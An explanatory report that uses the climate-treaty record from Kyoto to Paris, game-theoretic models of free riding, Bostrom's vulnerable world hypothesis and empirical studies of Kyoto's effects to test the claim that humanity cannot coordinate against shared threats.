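# Climate gridlock from Kyoto to Paris as evidence about humanity's ability to coordinate

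## What happened between Kyoto and Paris, and what is it said to prove?

Climate gridlock is the long failure of governments to reduce the world's greenhouse gas emissions, although almost all of them have agreed since 1992 that they should prevent dangerous climate change. These gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas, warm the whole planet wherever they are released, so no country can protect its own climate just by cutting its own emissions. The two main treaties are the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for industrialised countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which every country sets its own target. Global emissions rose under both. Some writers conclude that human institutions cannot solve large shared problems even when they recognise them, a claim this report calls *coordination incapacity*. Whether the climate record supports that claim depends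 a good deal on what blocked the cuts.

### The treaties and the emissions

An international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and again in 1985 to discuss signs that the climate was warming, partly because of human activity. Those meetings led to the founding of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization set up the panel in 1988 to assess the science for governments. Its first report followed in 1990, and the UN General Assembly then decided to open negotiations on a treaty (IPCC, 2018).

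Those negotiations produced the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which opened for signature at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Its stated aim is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere so as to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic [human-made] interference with the climate system" (quoted in IISD's *UN Framework Convention on Climate Change*). It came into force in 1994, and its members have met at a Conference of the Parties (COP) almost every year since 1995. The convention set out principles and left binding numerical targets to later agreements.

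At Kyoto in December 1997, industrialised countries accepted numerical targets for six greenhouse gases. The protocol became binding only in 2005, after Russia had ratified it, according to Penn State's *History of the UNFCCC and Kyoto Protocol*. The targets first applied to the period from 2008 to 2012, which began ten years after countries had agreed to them.

Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 to write a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. The Independent's *Paris climate change talks* recounts how the attempt failed amid disputes between rich and poor countries over who should do what. The meeting ended with an invitation to name voluntary, nonbinding targets for 2020. In Durban in 2011, governments set a 2015 deadline for an agreement that would apply to all countries, and they adopted it in Paris in December of that year. Each party must now prepare and report a nationally determined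 contribution (NDC), a climate pledge whose size the country itself decides.

Emissions rose over the same decades. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from Australia's national science agency, shows that fossil fuels released about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1960, 25 billion in 2000 and 38 billion in 2026. It labels the dips in the curve with two oil crises, the dissolution of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020, but no climate treaty. Total greenhouse gas emissions were 65 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990, according to EU Reporter's summary of *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2025) from the JRC, the European Commission's research service.

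Emissions growth has slowed sharply, though. Total carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and land use rose by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The slowdown coincided with the Paris years, but the timing alone doesn't show that the agreement caused it. Total emissions are still rising and are heading for a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), even though an oil shock from the conflict in Iran helped to cut fossil emissions by 0.4 per cent.

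### Two games that look alike

Governments may want a stable climate and still fail to secure one. The usual explanation starts from the idea of a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement even for a household that refused to help pay for it. That household is *free riding*, enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. If enough households do the same, the street stays dark. This is a *collective action problem*, in which each party follows its own interest and together they produce a result that is worse for all. Green (2023), in *Global Climate Policy Beyond the Paris Agreement*, describes how this became the prevailing view of climate change, "the mother of all collective-action problems". On this view, without firm commitments, laggard states will free ride on the efforts of the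 rest, so a treaty needs some means of enforcement.

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this point precise. Its central concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. This makes an equilibrium stable, even if the outcome is bad. Where everybody drives on the left, for example, no driver gains by moving to the right.

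Two neighbours, A and B, share a rutted lane. Each can bring a load of gravel or nothing. Whoever brings a load loses 3 units of money or trouble, and both neighbours gain 2 units each from smoother driving. In the table, A's result comes first and B's second.

| | B brings gravel | B brings nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A brings gravel** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A brings nothing** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B brings gravel, A gets 1 by doing the same and 2 by staying at home. If B brings nothing, A gets −1 by bringing gravel and 0 by staying at home. A does better to stay at home either way, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 0 when both could have had 1. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, where not cooperating is best for each party whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. A promise to bring gravel doesn't help, because each neighbour would gain by breaking it.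 A fine of more than 1 for bringing nothing would help, because bringing gravel would then be the better choice in every case. Much of the demand for a world authority over emissions is a demand for somebody who can collect that fine.

Now suppose the lane is in good condition, but the neighbours need a footbridge over a stream, and each must build half of it from their own bank. Each half costs its builder 3 and is useless without the other. The finished bridge is worth 5 to each neighbour.

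| | B builds half | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds half** | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not build** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Here A does best to build if B builds, and to do nothing if B does nothing. There are two equilibria, a good one in which both build and a bad one in which neither does. Doubt about each other keeps them in the bad one, since neither would gain by letting the other build alone. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*, meaning that cooperating is best for each party provided the others cooperate too. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but either alone can catch only a hare. A credible assurance of cooperation is enough to solve the problem, without fines.

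The neighbours are the same people in both cases, but someone who had watched them let the lane go to ruin would know rather little about whether they could build a bridge.

### The argument under test

The case that humanity cannot coordinate, and that it should adopt the remedy some writers propose, has five steps. The questions that determine whether each step holds are listed beside it.

| Step | Questions that test it |
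|---|---|
| 1. Governments knew of the danger. | Does fear of a catastrophe make countries cooperate? |
| 2. All states stood to gain if all of them cut emissions. | Why would countries that all want a stable climate keep emitting? Was the obstacle free riding, or a fight over who pays? |
| 3. Cuts stalled all the same. | Did Kyoto's binding targets cut emissions? How does the Paris method of pledge and review work, and has it cut emissions? |
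| 4. So humanity cannot coordinate against shared threats. | Could the same governments have succeeded with a different treaty? Does AI risk have the same structure as climate change? What have attempts to coordinate on AI shown so far? |
| 5. So humanity needs a global authority, human or artificial, to do it. | Does climate gridlock support handing decisions to a global authority? |

The premises are weaker than they look. "Knew" can cover many degrees of certainty. In 1995 the IPCC reported only a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and it was not until 2013 that it called human influence "extremely likely" to be the main cause of recent warming. Even if governments had been certain of the cause, they would still have been unsure how much warming brings disaster. The premise that all states stood to gain treats each country as having a single interest. Green points to the owners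 of oil fields, power stations and heavy industry, who lose money when governments cut emissions, however much everyone else benefits.

The argument depends mainly on inferring a general inability to coordinate from a single case, the stalled emissions cuts. That inference would be safe only if nothing specific to climate, or to the treaties governments happened to write, could explain the failure.

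### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), links failures of this kind to the need for global governance more carefully than most work does. The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has by then left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

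The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features. First, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. Second, global governance is limited, with "no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems" or protecting global commons, especially where states see their vital security at stake. Third, motives are diverse: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

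Climate change is Bostrom's model for one way such a world could meet disaster. In a *type-2b vulnerability*, as he calls it, technology has reached a level at which "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action", and the combined effect of those actions is devastating. His example, "worse global warming", imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so that the world faces a rise of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He does not present actual warming as a type-2b catastrophe.

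Bostrom imagines a private action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. A saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that half. Doubling the saving needed to tempt people, from 1 per cent of income to 2, would avert disaster only if the action's saving fell between those two figures.

In a *type-2a vulnerability*, a few powerful actors, usually states, can each devastate civilisation, and their situation gives them incentives to do so. The example is a "safe first strike", a nuclear stand-off in which whichever side attacks first survives more or less unharmed and destroys the other. This differs from climate change because one government could start the war, while no single driver or power station can wreck the climate.

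The difference affects the remedies. When the danger comes from a few states, a change of attitude in even two or three of them could help a great deal. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. That shortcut does not exist when billions of people each contribute a little. But emissions take a long time to build up to a dangerous level, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who slip through, which they could not do with first strikes. Bostrom names artificial intelligence among the technologies that might one day create a type-2a vulnerability, which is a reason for caution about applying lessons from climate to it.

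Bostrom argues that effective global governance would solve the problem in both types, since it could forbid the strike or compel every state to make its share of the emissions cuts. But he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of such an authority would outweigh its dangers. The premise is also weaker than the claim that humanity cannot coordinate, because a world without a *reliable* mechanism for solving its shared problems may still solve some of them.

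### Three meanings of "incapacity"

People who say that humanity cannot coordinate may mean any of three things, and the climate record bears on them quite unequally.

People who cite the gridlock may mean that human institutions can't coordinate on any problem. One clear success on a large shared threat would refute this, and nuclear history offers at least a partial one. Only nine states possess nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. But nuclear history also includes a failure, since both superpowers accepted for decades that the danger was real and still managed only limited disarmament. This mixed record fits an unreliable ability to coordinate much better than a complete inability.

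They may mean that institutions cannot solve one kind of problem, in which each party gains by holding back no matter what the others do. On this reading, climate gridlock is the gravelled lane on a global scale. It is a serious warning about any threat with the same payoffs, but it tells us much less about a threat that resembles the bridge.

Or they may mean that institutions are able but too slow. This reading has a fair amount of support. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly cut their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the decade before. UNEP examined 69 large cuts that countries or sectors made between 2000 and 2020, and 63 of them came within two years of a new or stronger climate policy, according to Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026). So governments can cut emissions, but the most ambitious path back to 1.5°C of warming that UNEP still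 considers possible, in its *Emissions Gap Report* (2026), requires global emissions to fall 45 per cent below 2025 levels by 2035. The countries' new pledges would deliver 11 to 15 per cent, even if every one were carried out.

Bostrom gives reasons to expect this slowness elsewhere too. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, bargain over its terms and build the institutions that will run it, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. If slowness is the main problem, how fast a threat arrives matters more than how many parties it involves. Thirty years separated the second Villach meeting from the Paris Agreement. Bostrom warns that the world could have far less time than that between when a danger becomes obvious to everyone and when protection must be in place. Protection could even be needed before the danger is obvious to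 everyone, if the danger is easy enough to deny.

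## Did Kyoto's binding targets cut emissions?

Kyoto is the only climate treaty that has put binding limits on national emissions, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of such limits. Every country that stayed in it met its target, some by buying permits from others. Economists' estimates of how much the treaty itself reduced these countries' emissions range from zero to about 9 per cent.

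### How the treaty worked

The protocol's Annex B set targets for 38 industrialised and ex-communist countries. Developing countries had none, in line with the division between rich and poor in the 1992 convention. Each target was a percentage of the country's 1990 emissions, and together the targets came to an average cut of about 5 per cent, according to UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*. The European Union promised to cut 8 per cent and Canada 6. Russia had only to stay at its 1990 level, and Iceland could exceed its own by 10 per cent. The targets applied to average emissions from 2008 to 2012, so one cold winter would not put a country in breach.

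A target was a budget of permits, each good for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. At the end of the period, a country had to hold as many permits as it had emitted tonnes. A country heading for a shortfall could cut emissions at home or use one of the treaty's mechanisms for getting more permits. Under emissions trading, it could buy spare permits from another country with a target. Under joint implementation, it could pay for a project in such a country, such as repairing a leaking gas network in Ukraine, and receive some of that country's permits for the tonnes saved. The Clean Development Mechanism issued credits for projects in developing countries, such as a wind farm in India.

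The argument for emissions trading was that cuts help the climate equally wherever they are made, so countries may as well make them where they are cheapest. But the Clean Development Mechanism let buyers earn credit for projects such as wind farms in India, which had no limit on its emissions. If a wind farm would have been built anyway, the buyer of its credits could emit more while nobody emitted less.

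These rules had no legal force until at least 55 countries had ratified the treaty, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36 per cent of it and Russia 17 per cent. After the American government rejected the treaty in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which did not ratify until November 2004. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, point out that even countries that had ratified had reason to put off expensive cuts while it was unclear whether the treaty would take effect.

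### A penalty that countries could leave behind

A country that ended the period short of permits had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, and it could not sell permits in the meantime.

By 2009 Canada's emissions were about 17 per cent above their 1990 level. For every 100 tonnes it had emitted in 1990, it had permits for 94 a year and was emitting 117. Five years at that rate would have left it 115 permits short, and the 30 per cent penalty would have raised the debt to about 150, more than a year and a half of its allowance. The environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of buying enough permits at about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

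But any member could leave on a year's notice once the treaty had applied to it for three years. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended. It faced no penalty, and nothing like the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members.

A country could avoid the penalty without leaving the protocol, because the penalty came out of its permits for the next period and no country had a target for that period unless it agreed to one. Kyoto therefore lacked what the neighbours with the rutted lane needed, a fine that neither could refuse to pay. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no target for 2013 to 2020. According to the UNFCCC, the amendment that set the new targets came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

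### Hot air

Heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed in the early 1990s, and emissions fell sharply as a result, years before the Kyoto conference. Governments still based these countries' targets on 1990 emissions, so Russia, Ukraine and others received far more permits than they could use. Critics called the surplus *hot air* because a country could sell these permits without having done anything to cut emissions.

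Suppose the treaty covers two countries, East and West, which each emitted 100 units in 1990. East promises to stay at that level, and West promises to cut its emissions by 6 per cent. East's factories then close for reasons unrelated to the climate, while West lets its emissions grow.

| | Emissions in 1990 | Permits per year | Emissions per year, 2008–2012 | Permits to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
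| East | 100 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| West | 100 | 94 | 110 | −16 |
| Together | 200 | 194 | 175 | 19 |

West buys 16 permits from East, and both countries comply. The group's emissions are now 12.5 per cent below 1990, well below its target, but the treaty caused none of that fall, and West is emitting more than at the start.

The real group did better than this, but not by much. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, examined the final accounts of the 36 countries that took part to the end, which excludes the United States and Canada. Only nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their targets allowed. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the emissions that the treaty capped, and they covered it with permits and credits from elsewhere. As a group, the 36 emitted 2.4 billion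 tonnes a year less than they were entitled to, and hot air accounted for 2.2 billion tonnes of that. Point Carbon (2012), a firm of carbon-market analysts, had projected a similar surplus of 12.6 billion tonnes over the five years. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency noted in *Too hot to handle* (2009) that Russia was by far the largest holder of the surplus.

So the group would have met its combined target even without hot air, with about 0.2 billion tonnes a year to spare. Shishlov and colleagues also test two other explanations for the surplus. Without the rules for counting carbon in forests and soils, it would have been 0.4 billion tonnes a year smaller. Had the United States and Canada taken part, they would have used up a net 1 billion tonnes a year. None of these three changes alone would have made the group miss its target. If their effects can simply be added together,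 however, they total 3.6 billion tonnes a year, and the group would have missed its target by more than a billion tonnes a year.

### Would emissions have fallen anyway?

Compliance figures compare a country's emissions with a target negotiated in 1997. To measure the treaty's effect, economists have to compare those emissions with what the country would have emitted without the treaty. Nobody can observe that amount, and most of the disagreement about Kyoto comes from different ways of estimating it.

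In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) compared average emissions in 1997–2000 and 2004–2007, before and after most members ratified the treaty, for 40 countries that produced more than 80 per cent of the world's emissions. Emissions per person grew by about 4 per cent in countries with Kyoto targets and by 20 per cent in countries without. That gap probably overstates the treaty's effect, since a government that expects its emissions to level off anyway has less reason to refuse a target.

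To get round this, the two economists needed something that predicts whether a country will accept a Kyoto target but doesn't itself affect emissions. They mainly used membership of the International Criminal Court, which deals with war crimes, because governments that like joining international bodies tend to join both. With this correction, and allowing for factors such as economic growth, they estimated that a Kyoto target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent.

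Aichele and Felbermayr also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which includes the carbon dioxide emitted abroad to make its imports and excludes what it emitted to make its exports. Carbon footprints did not fall. Imported emissions rose by 17 percentage points relative to domestic ones, or by 14 in the journal version, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012). The likely explanation is *carbon leakage*, in which emissions shift from countries that restrict them to countries that do not. For example, a steelmaker in a country with a target faces higher costs, so its customers buy steel from a country without one. They concluded that Kyoto had "at best no effect" on the world's emissions.

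That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. China joined the World Trade Organization at almost the same time as most members ratified Kyoto, and the growth in Chinese exports would have raised imported emissions even without a climate treaty. The estimate holds when the two economists drop China from the sample, but China's entry also changed what other countries bought and from whom. In a column for VoxEU, they used trade flows to estimate the extra carbon imports at about 40 per cent of the domestic emissions savings, or about 12 per cent on another measure. Leakage on that scale would offset a substantial part of Kyoto's effect, but not all of it.

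Almer and Winkler doubt that the targets reduced domestic emissions at all. Comparisons of countries with and without targets rely on the assumption that emissions in both groups would have followed parallel trends without the treaty. But emissions had been roughly flat since 1980 in the countries that took on targets, while they were climbing elsewhere. Any method that ignores this will mistake an existing difference for an effect of the treaty.

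They instead built a stand-in for each country. Canada's was a mixture of places without Kyoto targets, weighted so that the mixture's emissions followed Canada's as closely as possible up to ratification in 2002. If Canada's emissions then fell below the mixture's, the treaty might be the reason. They did this for 15 large Western emitters, once using middle- and high-income countries and once using American states, which resemble Europe and Canada more closely. They also built stand-ins for places that had never had a target, to see how big a gap can arise by chance.

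Canada's emissions never fell below those of its stand-in for long. When the stand-in was built from American states, Canada's emissions ended up 13 per cent above it. Across all 15 countries and every year up to 2010, this version of the test found one statistically significant reduction, in Belgium in 2005, and 26 significant increases. The method can detect a large shock, since it picked up the collapse of communism when the two economists tried it on Poland.

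It is much less certain that the method could detect a small effect. Even before ratification, when the stand-ins were supposed to match, the median country of the 15 typically differed from its American stand-in by about 7 per cent, which is the size of the whole effect that Aichele and Felbermayr claim. Averaging the 15 countries should remove some of this noise, and the average shows no reduction either, which counts in Almer and Winkler's favour. The journal version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of an effect, which is more careful than "no effect" and better matches what the method can show.

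Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related technique but estimated a single effect for all the ratifying industrialised countries together, reasoning that Kyoto was a collective undertaking. The data ran to 2012 and covered the full target period, unlike Almer and Winkler's. Maamoun found that emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without Kyoto. Pooling the countries makes a modest common effect easier to detect but hides which countries produced it.

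The highest recent estimate deserves the least weight because it does not measure the effect of binding targets. Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, used data on 197 countries from 1990 to 2020 to compare those that had ratified the protocol with those that had not yet done so. They report about 9 per cent lower carbon dioxide emissions after ratification. But they count every country that ratified, including China and Fiji, which had no target to meet.

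Maamoun and Winkler disagree less in conversation than in their papers. In Climate Foresight's *No, it wasn't successful*, Winkler says any reductions were minimal. In Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun says she thinks the world would have been worse off without the treaty but grants that its targets were not ambitious enough. Most of what these studies found would be compatible with a domestic cut of a few per cent, partly offset by higher emissions abroad.

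### The European carbon market

The clearest cuts came from a law that the European Union passed to meet its Kyoto target. The EU Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry and requires each plant to hold a permit for every tonne it emits. It initially covered about 12,000 plants, which emitted almost half of the EU's carbon dioxide. Plants are fined €100 for each tonne they emit without a permit, up from €40 in the first three years. They are bound by national law, so they cannot withdraw from the system as Canada could from Kyoto.

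Governments handed out too many permits in the market's pilot phase, and plants could not carry them over into 2008, so the price fell to zero by the end of 2007. The financial crisis then cut demand, and cheap credits from the Clean Development Mechanism pushed prices down further. From 2013, a permit for one tonne cost about €5 in most years, and many observers dismissed the system as a failure.

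Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, compared sectors that the market covered with uncovered sectors in the same countries, so they did not need to find similar countries outside the treaty. They used the uncovered sectors' emissions and each country's economic growth to estimate what the covered sectors would have emitted without the market. Actual emissions from 2008 onwards were on average 11.5 per cent lower than this estimate, with a margin of error from about 5 to 17 per cent. The total saving between 2008 and 2016 was 1.2 billion tonnes, which was 3.8 per cent of the EU's total emissions and almost half of the reduction the EU had promised at Kyoto.

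Bayer and Aklin argue that plants had reason to spend money on cutting emissions even when a permit cost €5, because owners of power stations plan decades ahead and believed that the market would last and prices would rise. Prices did rise, to about €25 by early 2020. A low price may also mean that plants have cut their emissions and need fewer permits.

Bayer and Aklin's estimate holds up when they account for renewable electricity. This matters because power stations differ from cars, and something other than the market, most likely subsidies for wind and solar, might have cut their emissions. The estimated saving also disappears when the analysis uses a false start year for the market. Bayer and Aklin cannot rule out leakage, in which emissions move to countries outside the market, so 1.2 billion tonnes is the most the market can have saved worldwide. But much of the saving came from electricity,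 and power generation is hard to move far from its customers.

This result is easier to reconcile with Almer and Winkler's than it seems. A saving of 3.8 per cent of total emissions would fall within the margin of error of their country-by-country comparison, and their data end only three years into the period when the market began to have a real effect. Some of Kyoto's effect may therefore have been real but too small to show up in national totals.

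### Who had no target

China's annual emissions rose from 3.57 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1997 to 5.88 billion in 2005, according to The National's *A quarter of a century on what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve* (2022), and to about 11.5 billion in 2021. The increase by 2005 was about 17 times the average yearly saving from the European carbon market. Kyoto required no cuts from China. The United States, the largest emitter until China overtook it in 2006, had no obligation either.

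The second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, covered even fewer of the large emitters. According to UN Climate Change's *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024), its members' emissions averaged 22 per cent below 1990 levels, against a goal of 18 per cent, although emissions rose in seven countries. The 1990 baseline makes this figure look better than it should, as it did the earlier one, and Nguyen and colleagues found no clear effect from the second round.

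Kyoto is therefore some evidence that governments keep their climate promises. Those that stayed in the treaty kept theirs, and Japan and Spain used its trading rules to cover small overshoots when they could have withdrawn. But no government has yet had to choose between deep cuts and a penalty it could not escape. Most members had promised little more than they were likely to do anyway, and Canada, which faced a large bill, left.

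## Why would countries that all want a stable climate keep emitting?

In 1992 Canada, like almost every other country, agreed that the world should avoid dangerous warming, but it later left the Kyoto Protocol. Economists who study free riding see these decisions as consistent, because a government can sincerely want a stable climate and still find that its own country does best when other countries make the cuts.

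### Why a shared interest is not enough

The theory goes back to *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the American economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. Social scientists had mostly assumed that they would. A member of a large group bears the whole cost of any contribution but receives only a small share of the benefit, so a rational member holds back even when everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it. Large groups act only if somebody forces their members to contribute or separately rewards those who do. Olson thought that most trade unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership for this reason.

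Small groups can do better, because one member may benefit enough from the shared good to provide some of it alone. Olson expected even these groups to provide less than would be best for everyone. He also noticed a tendency towards "the 'exploitation' of the great by the small", in which the largest member does most of the work and the others do little.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats Olson's argument as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, like the rutted lane with a whole village living along it. A government can tax the villagers to mend the road, but nobody can tax governments. Since no third party can enforce a treaty either, the economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built a theory of treaties around the *self-enforcing agreement*, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains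 by joining.

### Why the treaty stops at three

Barrett works through a simple case in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (1995), a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). There are N identical countries. Each chooses an amount of abatement, q, meaning how far it cuts its emissions below what they would otherwise be. Q is the abatement of all the countries together. Every unit of it is worth b to every country, wherever it takes place. A country pays only for its own abatement, and each further unit costs more than the last, since countries make the cheapest cuts first. A country's net benefit is

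bQ − (c/2)q²

where c sets how steeply costs rise. The next unit of abatement costs cq. A country acting alone goes on cutting until that cost equals its own benefit, b, so it abates b/c. It ignores what its cuts are worth to everyone else.

Now suppose k countries sign a treaty and choose the abatement that is best for the group as a whole. A unit of abatement is worth kb to the group, so each member abates kb/c. Outsiders still abate b/c.

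To see whether a member would do better to leave, it helps to measure abatement in units of b/c and money in units of b²/c. A country acting alone then abates 1, and a member of a treaty of k countries abates k. When one member leaves, its own abatement falls from k to 1. Each of the k − 1 remaining members also abates 1 less, because the group has one country fewer to benefit. Total abatement falls by 2(k − 1), and the country that left loses that much benefit. But it saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. Staying is at least as good as leaving if

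2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2

which rearranges to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. This holds only if k lies between 1 and 3, so no treaty with more than three members is stable. The loss from leaving grows in step with the size of the treaty, while the saving grows with its square.

Here is the result for ten countries, in units of b²/c.

| Treaty members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
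|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

If two of the ten countries sign a treaty, each one's payoff rises from 9.5 to 10. A third gets 11.5 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that a country in this position joins. A fourth would drop from 15.5 to 14 by joining, so the treaty stops at three members. Full cooperation would give every country 50, but a country that then left would get 81.5 if the other nine kept cooperating. The three-member treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

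The condition for stability does not depend on the number of countries in the world, so as that number grows, a stable treaty achieves a smaller share of what full cooperation would. A treaty of three always adds six units of abatement. Among 190 equal countries, it would raise the total from 190 units to 196, while full cooperation would raise it to 36,100.

Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, arrives at the same limit of three and credits it to several economists working in the early 1990s, including Barrett, Michael Hoel, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco. Using a model fitted to real economies, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) similarly concluded in *Climate Clubs* that unless members penalise outsiders, the only stable coalitions are those that barely cut emissions.

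### How much depends on the assumptions

The number three is not a literal prediction. Harstad points out that some real coalitions are much larger, and 36 countries with targets stayed in Kyoto to the end of its first period. In the FAO study, Barrett tries other cost and benefit curves and finds that a stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them, but it has many members only where full cooperation would achieve little more than countries do by themselves. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection*, found that large treaties can also be stable where one country's pollution does little harm to another, which is hardly true of carbon dioxide. In all these versions, damage rises smoothly, with no threshold at which it becomes catastrophic.

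The model also assumes that members aim for whatever is best for the group, but a treaty can have many more members if it asks for less. Suppose all ten countries promise to abate 2 units each instead of 10. Each then gets 18. A country that broke its promise while the others kept theirs would get 18.5, a gain of only 0.5. If all ten had promised 10 units, the gain from breaking the promise would be 40.5. With the smaller promises, the ten countries also get 180 in total, compared with 143 under the treaty of three.

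Barrett (1999) uses this kind of reasoning in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* to favour "broad but shallow" climate treaties over "narrow but deep" ones. Every country may then join the treaty and keep its promises, but still free ride by agreeing only to weak targets. Kyoto fits this description well because its targets were undemanding. High compliance is therefore poor evidence that free riding isn't a problem.

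Barrett also argues that a treaty able to keep its members can make them comply. A country can gain no more by cheating than by leaving, so a punishment harsh enough to keep it in the treaty is also harsh enough to make it comply. Before the Kyoto Protocol came into force, Barrett complained that its negotiators had focused on targets and given little thought to how to enforce them. Canada's withdrawal a decade later supported this criticism.

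The model also assumes that all countries are equal, and dropping that assumption makes the outlook somewhat better. Imagine that four of the ten countries merge. The new country would act like a treaty of four that nobody can leave, and the world's total gain would rise from 95 to 185. The merged country would gain 56, compared with the 38 its four parts gained in total before. But each of the six small countries would more than double its gain, from 9.5 to 21.5, while doing nothing extra, which is what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

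China, the United States and the European Union are the closest real equivalent to a small group that might solve the problem by itself. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, doubted that any such group could do so readily. By their figures, China produced 23 per cent of net emissions and the United States 12 per cent, while everyone else produced about two thirds.

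Payments between countries offer only limited help. If a fourth country joined the treaty of three, the existing members would each gain 2.5 and the newcomer would lose 1.5, so they could easily afford to pay it to join. But then each of the original three would do better to leave and let the rest pay. In the journal version of their paper, *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments could enlarge a treaty, even to include every country, but only if countries had some way of committing themselves to it, which can't be assumed when an agreement has to be self-enforcing.

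Negotiators could also tie the climate to a second issue. Members might, for example, share new technology only with each other. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) examines this strategy. To keep all ten countries in, the benefits that an outsider missed would have to be worth at least 31.5, because a country gets 81.5 by leaving and 50 by staying. A penalty of the same size would also work. In the *climate club* that Nordhaus proposed, the penalty is a tariff that members put on imports from outsiders. But penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so a threat to use them may not be believable.

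### Threats and second thoughts

Some economists think that large treaties can hold together without any such extras. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the pessimistic view that only small groups of countries will ever sign with the optimistic view that all of them can. Much depends on what a country expects the others to do if it leaves. In Barrett's model, they adjust their abatement slightly and carry on, so a country that left the treaty of ten would get 81.5. If they abandoned the treaty altogether, it would get only 9.5, so it would stay. Barrett objects that the nine remaining countries would not do this, because they could get 41.5 each by cooperating among themselves and would get only 9.5 each if they gave up the treaty to punish the deserter.

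Governments set climate policy repeatedly, which makes such threats more plausible. Suppose all ten countries cooperate, and all will stop cooperating for good if any of them cheats. A country that cheats gets 90.5 instead of 50 in the first round, a gain of 40.5, because the others are still abating 10 units each. In every later round it gets 9.5 instead of 50, a loss of 40.5. Cheating therefore leaves it no better off as long as it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Barrett shows that the same condition applies however many countries there are.

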